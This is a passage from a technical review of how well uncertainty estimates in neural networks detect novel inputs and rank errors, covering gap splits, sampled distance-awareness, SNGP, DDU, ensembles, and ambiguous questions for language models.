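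Standard benchmarks don't reveal this fault because their test data is selected at random, so the test points lie among the training points. Foong and colleagues built "gap splits" from the same datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the data by that variable, trained on the two outer thirds and tested on the middle third. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on the random splits, but in the gaps of two datasets it failed about as badly as an ordinary network. The ordinary network's log loss there was dozens or even hundreds of units worse than that of the linearised Laplace approximation, an older method that keeps the dependence between weights. On three other datasets the ordinary network was competitive, presumably because little in the gap data was unexpected.

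A model that is under-confident everywhere would also avoid very high log loss in the gaps. Suppose a model's errors are 0.1 on familiar inputs and 1 in the gap. The table gives the log loss for three choices of error bar, assuming a bell-shaped prediction. Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.

| Predicted standard deviation | Log loss, familiar inputs | Log loss, gap |
|---|---|---|
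| 0.1 everywhere | −0.88 | 48.6 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 on the data, 1 in the gap | −0.88 | 1.42 |

The gap alone cannot separate the last two models, so Foong and colleagues also require good results on the random splits. Only the linearised Laplace approximation met both requirements.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) repeated the test in five dimensions, measuring uncertainty along lines between randomly placed clusters. Unlike a GP, mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) found the same overconfidence in two dimensions. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) gives a more favorable view of mean-field inference, noting that the proof covers only one hidden layer and showing uncertainty in the gap growing as the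 network gets deeper. Both sides agree that deep mean-field networks can represent this uncertainty, but they disagree about how well the networks do so after training.

### Sampled distance-awareness

Ataei and colleagues turned the definition of distance awareness into a score in September 2026. Their networks consist of splines, curves made of pieces that join at points called knots, and they choose the knots from the training inputs. To compute sampled distance-awareness, they draw random points and count the share that satisfy

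∇u(x) · (x − τ) ≥ 0

Here τ is the knot nearest to x, and ∇u(x) points in the direction in which the uncertainty u rises fastest. The product is positive if uncertainty rises as x moves directly away from τ, and negative if it falls.

They used the score to measure the damage from "fictitious knots", their term for points without data where the main part of their earlier method's error bound wrongly dropped to zero. Five real knots in a plane create 20 fictitious ones. To correct the bound, they take the larger of its original value and a value proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. The original bound still applies only in a small box around each real knot.

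They tested the correction on a smooth function of two variables and on locating faces in photographs, which they had reduced to 100 numbers each.

| | Two dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Original bound, one layer | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Original bound, two layers | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| Corrected bound, one layer | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Corrected bound, two layers | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Ensemble, one layer | 44.9% | 52.1% |
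| Ensemble, two layers | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |

Ataei and colleagues summarise this as a rise from roughly 85 percent to 98–99 percent. The 85 percent figure comes from the two-dimensional task, since the original bound already scored about 96 percent on the faces.

The correction was almost certain to raise the score, because the score measures whether uncertainty rises with distance from the knots, and the correction adds a term that does. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* uses an even simpler method that would also raise the score. It takes the average distance to nearby training points as the uncertainty. With a single neighbour, this uncertainty rises with distance by construction, whether or not the model's errors do.

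More seriously, the condition accepts constant uncertainty, as does the definition behind it. Constant uncertainty makes the product zero at every point, so the model scores 100 percent. Model A and the uniform guesser would therefore match the GP in two dimensions and beat it on the faces. Requiring the product to be greater than zero, instead of at least zero, fixes this, and both models then score 0 percent.

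The strict version still does not measure how much uncertainty rises, so flattening a two-class network's probabilities does not change its score. It also penalises a model that has already reached maximum entropy far from the data. A tester can avoid this by leaving out points where uncertainty is at its maximum, provided that uncertainty is lower near the data.

The choice of sampled points can greatly change the result. Suppose an ordinary two-class network has its decision boundary at 0 and one training point on each side, at −3 and 3. Its uncertainty peaks at the boundary, so it rises with distance from the nearest training point between −3 and 3, and falls with distance outside that range. The network scores 100 percent if the sampled points lie between −3 and 3, 50 percent if between −6 and 6, and 25 percent if between −12 and 12. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge the related problem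 that uniform sampling can understate a failure confined to small regions around the fictitious knots.

Their reference points are questionable too. In two dimensions, they drew 1,000 training points from a square but measured distance only from the five they had chosen as knots. A random point in the square is on average about 0.06 from the nearest training point and about 0.9 from the nearest knot, ignoring edge effects. An ensemble trained on all 1,000 points has data almost everywhere in the square, so we shouldn't expect it to be more certain near the knots. Its score of about 50 percent therefore does not show that it would be overconfident far from its data. A fairer test would measure distance from every training point and include samples from outside the square.

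### Ambiguous inputs and novel ones

A distance-aware model that reports its uncertainty as a single number can still fail to distinguish an ambiguous digit from a shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of clear and ambiguous digits. They made the ambiguous digits with a network that compresses images of digits into short codes and turns codes back into images. They mixed the codes of two digits to produce images that look like something in between. An ensemble of digit classifiers supplied several plausible labels for each image, and they discarded as junk any image on which the classifiers disagreed too much. Dirty-MNIST contains equal numbers of these ambiguous digits and ordinary ones.

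They trained three networks on it and used Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as the novel data. They scored novelty by both softmax entropy and DDU's feature density.

| Network | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small older design | 0.022 | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.021 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 0.023 | 0.830 | 0.999 |

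The three networks have nearly the same ECE and entropy AUROC. Only the density shows that the residual network kept clothing and digits apart in its features.

The AUROC of 0.84 is an average over clear and ambiguous digits, so it can hide poor separation on the ambiguous ones. If entropy separated the clothing perfectly from the clear digits, its AUROC against the ambiguous digits would be only 0.68. If only 1 percent of the digits were ambiguous, the same scores would give an overall AUROC of 0.997, and the confusion would be very hard to notice. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise argue that entropy works well on standard benchmarks because those datasets contain few ambiguous images.

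Density alone does not pass the whole test either. Clear and ambiguous digits have overlapping densities, so DDU also uses softmax entropy. A more direct check is to compare the model's probabilities with the votes of many human labellers. If 26 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 24 call it a dog, a good model should give "cat" a probability of about 0.52, and the uniform guesser's 0.1 is clearly wrong.

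Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the distinction through active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses the examples it is most uncertain about and receives their labels. They offered the model 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU, which chose by feature density, reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels, while a network that chose by softmax entropy never got above about 50 percent. SNGP also did much worse than DDU, probably because it measures uncertainty by entropy, which rises for ambiguous inputs as well as distant ones.

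On more ordinary data, active learning is a weak test of whether a model recognizes novel inputs. Hofman and colleagues found that measures of total uncertainty, which include ambiguity, worked at least as well as measures of epistemic uncertainty. On their tabular datasets, no uncertainty method beat a plain network that chose the examples with the smallest gap between its top two classes.

### Five models compared

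The table compares five invented ten-class models. The constant pessimist is model A and the distance-aware network is model B. The flattened network is model B with its logits divided by 10. The ordinary network matches model B on familiar images and on nine out of ten novel ones, but its confidence is 0.99 on the rest. The results for sampled distance-awareness use the line with training points at −3 and 3, sampled from −6 to 6. For model B and its flattened version, they rely on the assumption that uncertainty rises with distance at every point.

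| Test | Constant pessimist | Uniform guesser | Flattened network | Ordinary network | Distance-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, novel inputs | 2.266 | 2.303 | 2.302 | 1.965 | 2.175 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.76 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 1.70 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Entropy ratio, novel to familiar | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
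| Sampled distance-awareness, published | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Sampled distance-awareness, strict | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Mean entropy on novel inputs ranks the three under-confident models above the distance-aware one. Only the distance-aware network does well on both log loss on familiar data and the strict distance test, so these two tests are enough to identify it. AUROC could replace the distance test only if the novel data included enough of the inputs on which the ordinary network is overconfident.

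Telling all five models apart takes at least three pass-or-fail tests, because two tests give only four combinations of results. Accuracy, log loss and the strict distance test are one set that works. The pessimist passes only accuracy, the guesser passes nothing, the flattened network fails only log loss, and the ordinary network fails only the distance test. If the familiar data include ambiguous inputs, a developer also needs a test like Dirty-MNIST, because a model could pass all three tests and still give a smudged digit and a shoe the same score.

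## Does distance awareness make a model's uncertainty more trustworthy in practice?

A distance-aware model can warn its user that an input is unfamiliar, but users often care more about whether its answer is wrong. The hospital model trained on men was often right about women, even though they were unfamiliar to it. A model can also misread a smudged digit that is much like those it trained on.

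Suppose a classifier labels 100 ordinary photographs and 100 blurred ones, and gets 5 of the ordinary ones and 20 of the blurred ones wrong. Its uncertainty is higher for every blurred photograph than for any ordinary one, but is otherwise random. The uncertainty has an AUROC of 1 for detecting blurred photographs. Its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.67, because a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one 67 percent of the time. If the classifier got only 5 of the blurred photographs wrong, the AUROC for errors would be 0.5, while the AUROC for blurred photographs would still be 1.

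Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that most OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, because a model can be unsure of an input's label, or give it unusual features, even when the input comes from the training distribution.

### Scoring how well uncertainty ranks errors

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the uncertainty from SNGP, DDU and similar methods predicts a network's errors. They call this property calibration, but ECE measures a different property, the match between confidence and accuracy. They checked only whether wrong answers got higher uncertainty than right ones, because most of the methods output a distance or a density instead of a probability. They measured this with AUROC and their own metric, the relative area under the lift curve.

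To compute the lift-curve score, they sort the N predictions from most to least certain. F(i) is the accuracy on the i most certain predictions, and A is the accuracy to expect from a random order, which is the model's overall accuracy. The area is

AULC = (1/N) Σᵢ F(i)/A − 1

They then divide this area by the area for the best possible order, in which every wrong answer comes last. The best order scores 1, and a random order scores 0 on average. A negative score means the model tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

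The table gives both measures for a model that gets four out of five answers right.

| Place of the wrong answer, from most to least certain | AUROC | Lift-curve score |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| First | 0 | −1.60 |

With the wrong answer in fourth place, the accuracies on the first one to five predictions are 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 and averaging gives 1.1375, so the area is 0.1375. The best order has an area of 0.2, so the lift-curve score is 0.1375/0.2, or about 0.69. AUROC drops by 0.25 each time the wrong answer moves up one place, while the lift-curve score drops faster near the top of the list, so it penalizes a confident mistake more heavily.

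Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions, so neither can detect blanket under-confidence.

### Corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the networks on the original test photographs and on CIFAR-10-C and its CIFAR-100 counterpart, which contain 15 kinds of damage at five intensities. Besides SNGP and DDU, they tested MIR and DCU, two methods that use feature density. MIR trains the network to keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the image. DCU first trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. For dropout and ensembles, they measured uncertainty as the disagreement between predictions.

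| | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | Lift-curve score, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | Lift-curve score, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
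| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |

Dropout and ensembles ranked errors best. Among methods that need a single pass through one network, only SNGP beat softmax entropy on both measures for both datasets.

DCU was better than dropout at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at predicting errors on the damaged photographs. When the networks trained on CIFAR-10 received pictures of house numbers, DCU detected them with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.885 for dropout. For predicting errors on the damaged photographs, dropout had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.794 for DCU.

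### Street scenes

The next experiments used semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel, so each pixel has its own uncertainty score. One test added the same 15 kinds of damage to Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets. The other used CARLA-C, which Postels and colleagues built with a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes from four virtual towns, then gradually lowered the sun to 5 degrees below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

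| | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | Lift-curve score, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, CARLA-C | Lift-curve score, CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

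On the simulated scenes, DDU ranked errors slightly worse than chance. On CARLA-C, softmax entropy was slightly ahead of SNGP on both measures and had the best lift-curve score of all six methods, although the paper states that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy. Distance awareness brought no measurable gain in predicting errors on the more realistic of the two shifts.

These averages can hide large mistakes. In one scene with the sun below the horizon, the networks labelled nearly the whole sky as "building". The plain network was the most confident in this answer, while SNGP, MIR and dropout were more uncertain.

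### Was DDU at its best?

The same study may understate DDU's performance. In it, DDU separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.663, the lowest of seven methods, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979. Postels and colleagues used public code for SNGP and DUQ but list none for DDU, so their version may have differed from the original. A poor density estimate would have hurt both novelty detection and error ranking.

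They also scored DDU by feature density alone, without the softmax entropy that forms the other half of the method.

MIR gives cleaner evidence against density as a predictor of errors. Its density detected images of house numbers as novel inputs, with an AUROC of 0.916. But it ranked errors only about as well as softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C, and clearly worse on the other three datasets.

### Does stronger regularisation help?

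If preserving distances makes uncertainty more useful, preserving them more strictly should improve the ranking of errors. To test this, Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits with different strengths of regularisation. They rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and measured how the lift-curve score varied with regularisation strength.

| | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
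|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The signs of the correlations for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret. Their setting is the bound on the spectral norm, so a smaller value means stronger regularisation, and the paper does not state whether the correlations account for this. If they do not, looser bounds went with better rankings for SNGP and tighter bounds with better rankings for DDU. If they do, the reverse is true. Either way, the same technique had opposite effects in the two methods.

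For DUQ, heavier penalties for distorting distances were associated with worse rankings. When the researchers chose the penalty weight by held-out loss, the best value was 0 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, meaning no penalty. MIR, which preserves information about the input but is not designed to preserve distances, gave the clearest improvement.

Rotation is an imperfect test. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network that confidently answers "9" counts as wrong even though a person would also read it as a 9.

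### Why distance can miss errors

Postels and colleagues suspect that stronger regularisation didn't help because spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between images, and that distance can be large even when two images show the same thing.

A density score does not account for the model's prediction. For example, an unusual background can make a photograph's features rare without making the animal in it harder to recognise. An animal that looks like a cross between two classes can have common features and still be hard to classify. SNGP avoids part of this problem because it calculates uncertainty from its predicted probabilities.

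A third explanation is that feature density does not measure uncertainty about the weights. It describes where the training data lie in the features of one trained network, but other networks might fit the same data and disagree about a new input. Dropout and ensembles compare several sets of weights, so they can measure some of this disagreement.

SNGP still ranked errors on the damaged photographs better than softmax entropy, and it took little extra time, at 0.44 milliseconds per image compared with 0.36 for the plain network and 5.17 for ten dropout passes. Developers can also combine SNGP with an ensemble, and Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the two have complementary benefits. This fits the third explanation, because a single SNGP network treats only its output weights as uncertain, while the members of an ensemble also differ in their hidden layers.

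### A distance-aware layer without the Lipschitz constraint

Others have tried to replace spectral normalisation. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, propose DDAR, which does not require the hidden layers to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition. The network learns a set of prototypes, or reference points in its feature space, and compares each input's features z with every prototype p by their cosine similarity:

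cos(z, p) = z·p / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

The model applies an exponential function to these similarities and uses the results in place of the original features. An output layer like DUQ's then measures their distance from a central point for each class. Two extra terms in the loss push the prototypes apart and discourage the network from relying on only one of them.

Their case against the usual constraint rests on a bound from probability theory. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and a function f never stretches distances by more than a factor of τ, then

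P(|f(x) − mean of f| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / (2τ²σ²))

With σ = 1 and s = 2, the bound falls from 0.27 at τ = 1 to 0.0007 at τ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small τ pulls the features together and makes collapse worse. But the bound concerns absolute distances. A network that halved every distance would have more concentrated features, yet a Gaussian process with half the length-scale would separate the inputs just as well.

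DDAR can also miss differences in distance because cosine similarity ignores the length of z. Two inputs whose features point in the same direction get identical similarities, however far apart the features are. The proof that DDAR preserves distance gives only an upper limit on stretching, so it does not rule out collapse.

With images of house numbers as the novel data, DDAR with 256 prototypes had an AUROC of 0.949 after training on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.940 for SNGP. After training on CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.829 and 0.821, a difference within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether DDAR ranks errors well on damaged images, so the main objection to distance-based methods remains.

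### Adding uncertainty to a finished network

SNGP requires changes to the network before training. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, from 2026, studies methods that developers can apply after training. These methods treat the trained network as approximately linear in its weights for small changes. To draw one sample, they perturb the weights at random and train the linear model until its outputs match the original network's on the training data. Repeating this gives a set of models that agree on the training data but can disagree elsewhere. One version perturbs all the weights, and another uses less compute by perturbing only those in the last layer.

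The paper compared both versions with SNGP only on two-dimensional data. Its experiments on real images left SNGP out, so they do not show which approach is better there.

Those experiments measured error detection and novelty detection separately. The error test compared wrong and right answers on familiar images. The novelty test compared novel images only with familiar ones that the network classified correctly, because high uncertainty is desirable on the familiar images it got wrong. The table gives the AUROC for 50-layer residual networks trained on each CIFAR dataset, with the other as novel data. The uncertainty score is the variance of the predicted class's probability.

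| | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Novelty, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | Novelty, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.770 | 0.792 |
| Last layer only | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.783 | 0.797 |

The last-layer version did about as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. Much of that lead came from the choice of uncertainty score. With mutual information instead of variance, all three methods had an AUROC between 0.841 and 0.856 for detecting errors and between 0.878 and 0.891 for detecting novel inputs.

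Sampling the last layer's weights took 34 seconds on CIFAR-10, while sampling all the weights took more than seven minutes. The paper concludes that uncertainty comes mainly from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. However, both versions stay close to a single trained network, so comparing them doesn't test what a network with quite different features would add. The errors were also made on undamaged images, and may be easier to rank than errors under the shifts that Postels and colleagues tested.

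### Dropout can be pessimistic about everything

Dropout ranked errors very well on the damaged CIFAR photographs, but it does not work as well in every network. In the last-layer study, dropout variance had an AUROC of 0.500 on ImageNet for detecting both errors and novel inputs. A value of exactly 0.500 suggests that dropout produced almost no usable variation in that network.

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, found the opposite problem in biology. They compared dropout, ensembles and Bayesian neural networks on predicting which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and on identifying a cell's type from its gene activity. Dropout matched the Bayesian networks on the first task, but on the second the dropout model was uncertain about every cell. That model had only ten units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.3,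 so switching off a few units may have disrupted every prediction.

Testing only on unfamiliar cells could have made this look like caution. Saran and colleagues did not test a distance-aware method, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

### Disagreement can shrink in larger models

Ensembles have a different weakness, which may grow with the size of their networks. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how disagreement between models can disappear when each model is itself an average. He calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. If a researcher divides an ensemble into groups, then

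total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

In the earlier example of the shoe, two networks were certain of "1" and two of "7", which gave a disagreement of 0.693. If we pair each network that answers "1" with one that answers "7", both pairs average 0.5 for each digit, so their averages are identical. All the disagreement is within the pairs, and anyone who sees only the averages would think the shoe was an ambiguous digit.

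As the groups grow, the disagreement between their average predictions approaches zero. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When he compared larger groups, they disagreed less on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those images declined slightly.

He suggests that a wide neural network may work like an ensemble, because its layers average the signals from many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and made the networks up to 128 times wider. As the networks widened, their mean disagreement fell from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing and from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits still rose from 0.824 to 0.848, so detection did not get worse.

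Disagreement therefore fell, but it ranked inputs slightly better. A developer who kept the same warning threshold after switching to wider networks would probably flag fewer pictures of clothing, even though the new ensemble separates them better. But the ranking can also get worse. Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection deteriorated significantly for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

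In another experiment, he extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their mean disagreement about clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the full width. This fits the idea that wide networks contain hidden disagreement but does not prove it. The extracted networks did not improve detection, with an AUROC of 0.838 using entropy as the score, compared with 0.843 for the original network.

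SNGP and DDU do not measure disagreement between networks, so this kind of collapse does not affect them directly, but feature collapse still can.

### Language models and questions with several right answers

Language models often face questions with more than one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that common uncertainty estimates work well on questions with one answer but perform near chance on ambiguous ones. The problem resembles the confusion that Dirty-MNIST exposed in image classifiers.

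The study treats epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's distribution, p:

gap = Σₖ p*ₖ ln(p*ₖ / pₖ)

When there is one right answer, this gap is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Entropy is a useful warning sign in this case. If a model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, the gap must be at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Low entropy does not guarantee a small gap, but confident mistakes must be rare if the model is usually right.

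This connection fails when a question is ambiguous. Suppose a model is asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and it gives "Elsa" a probability of 0.67 and "Anna" 0.33. Its entropy is 0.63. If the true proportions are the same, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones is zero. On a question with a single right answer, the model could give the same two probabilities with only 0.33 on the right answer, and the gap would be 1.11. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

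To measure this effect, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for ambiguous questions by counting how often each answer appears in Wikipedia together with the subject of the question. This gave them two test sets, MAQA with 468 questions and AmbigQA with 2,553. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has one answer.

They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the base version of Gemma 3. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger gap, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. The probe is a small network that predicts the gap from the model's internal activations. The ensemble combines Gemma with a Llama and a Qwen model.

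| | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all models and estimators, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. On the most ambiguous questions, some uncertainty estimates were higher where the gap was smaller, the reverse of what they should be.

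These models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and better models may have smaller gaps. But the argument about probabilities applies to models of any size.

A model can have a large gap and still answer correctly. When asked to name one part of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), a model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but its distribution is far from the one estimated from Wikipedia. The study therefore shows that these estimates fail to measure how well a model's distribution reflects the range of correct answers, but not that they fail to predict false answers.

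Distance awareness could in principle help here. The fire triangle question is probably familiar to a language model even though it has several answers, so a separate measure of familiarity could keep the model's high entropy from being mistaken for ignorance. Tomov and colleagues did not test such a measure. The language evidence for SNGP and DDAR comes from BERT, a 2018 network, tested on CLINC chatbot requests, where DDAR matched SNGP's AUROC of 0.969.

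That task has a fixed list of classes and known training sentences. A model that writes free text has no short list of possible answers, and its training data is usually not public. To measure a question's distance from that data, an outside developer would first have to find a substitute for it, as Tomov and colleagues did when they counted facts in Wikipedia.
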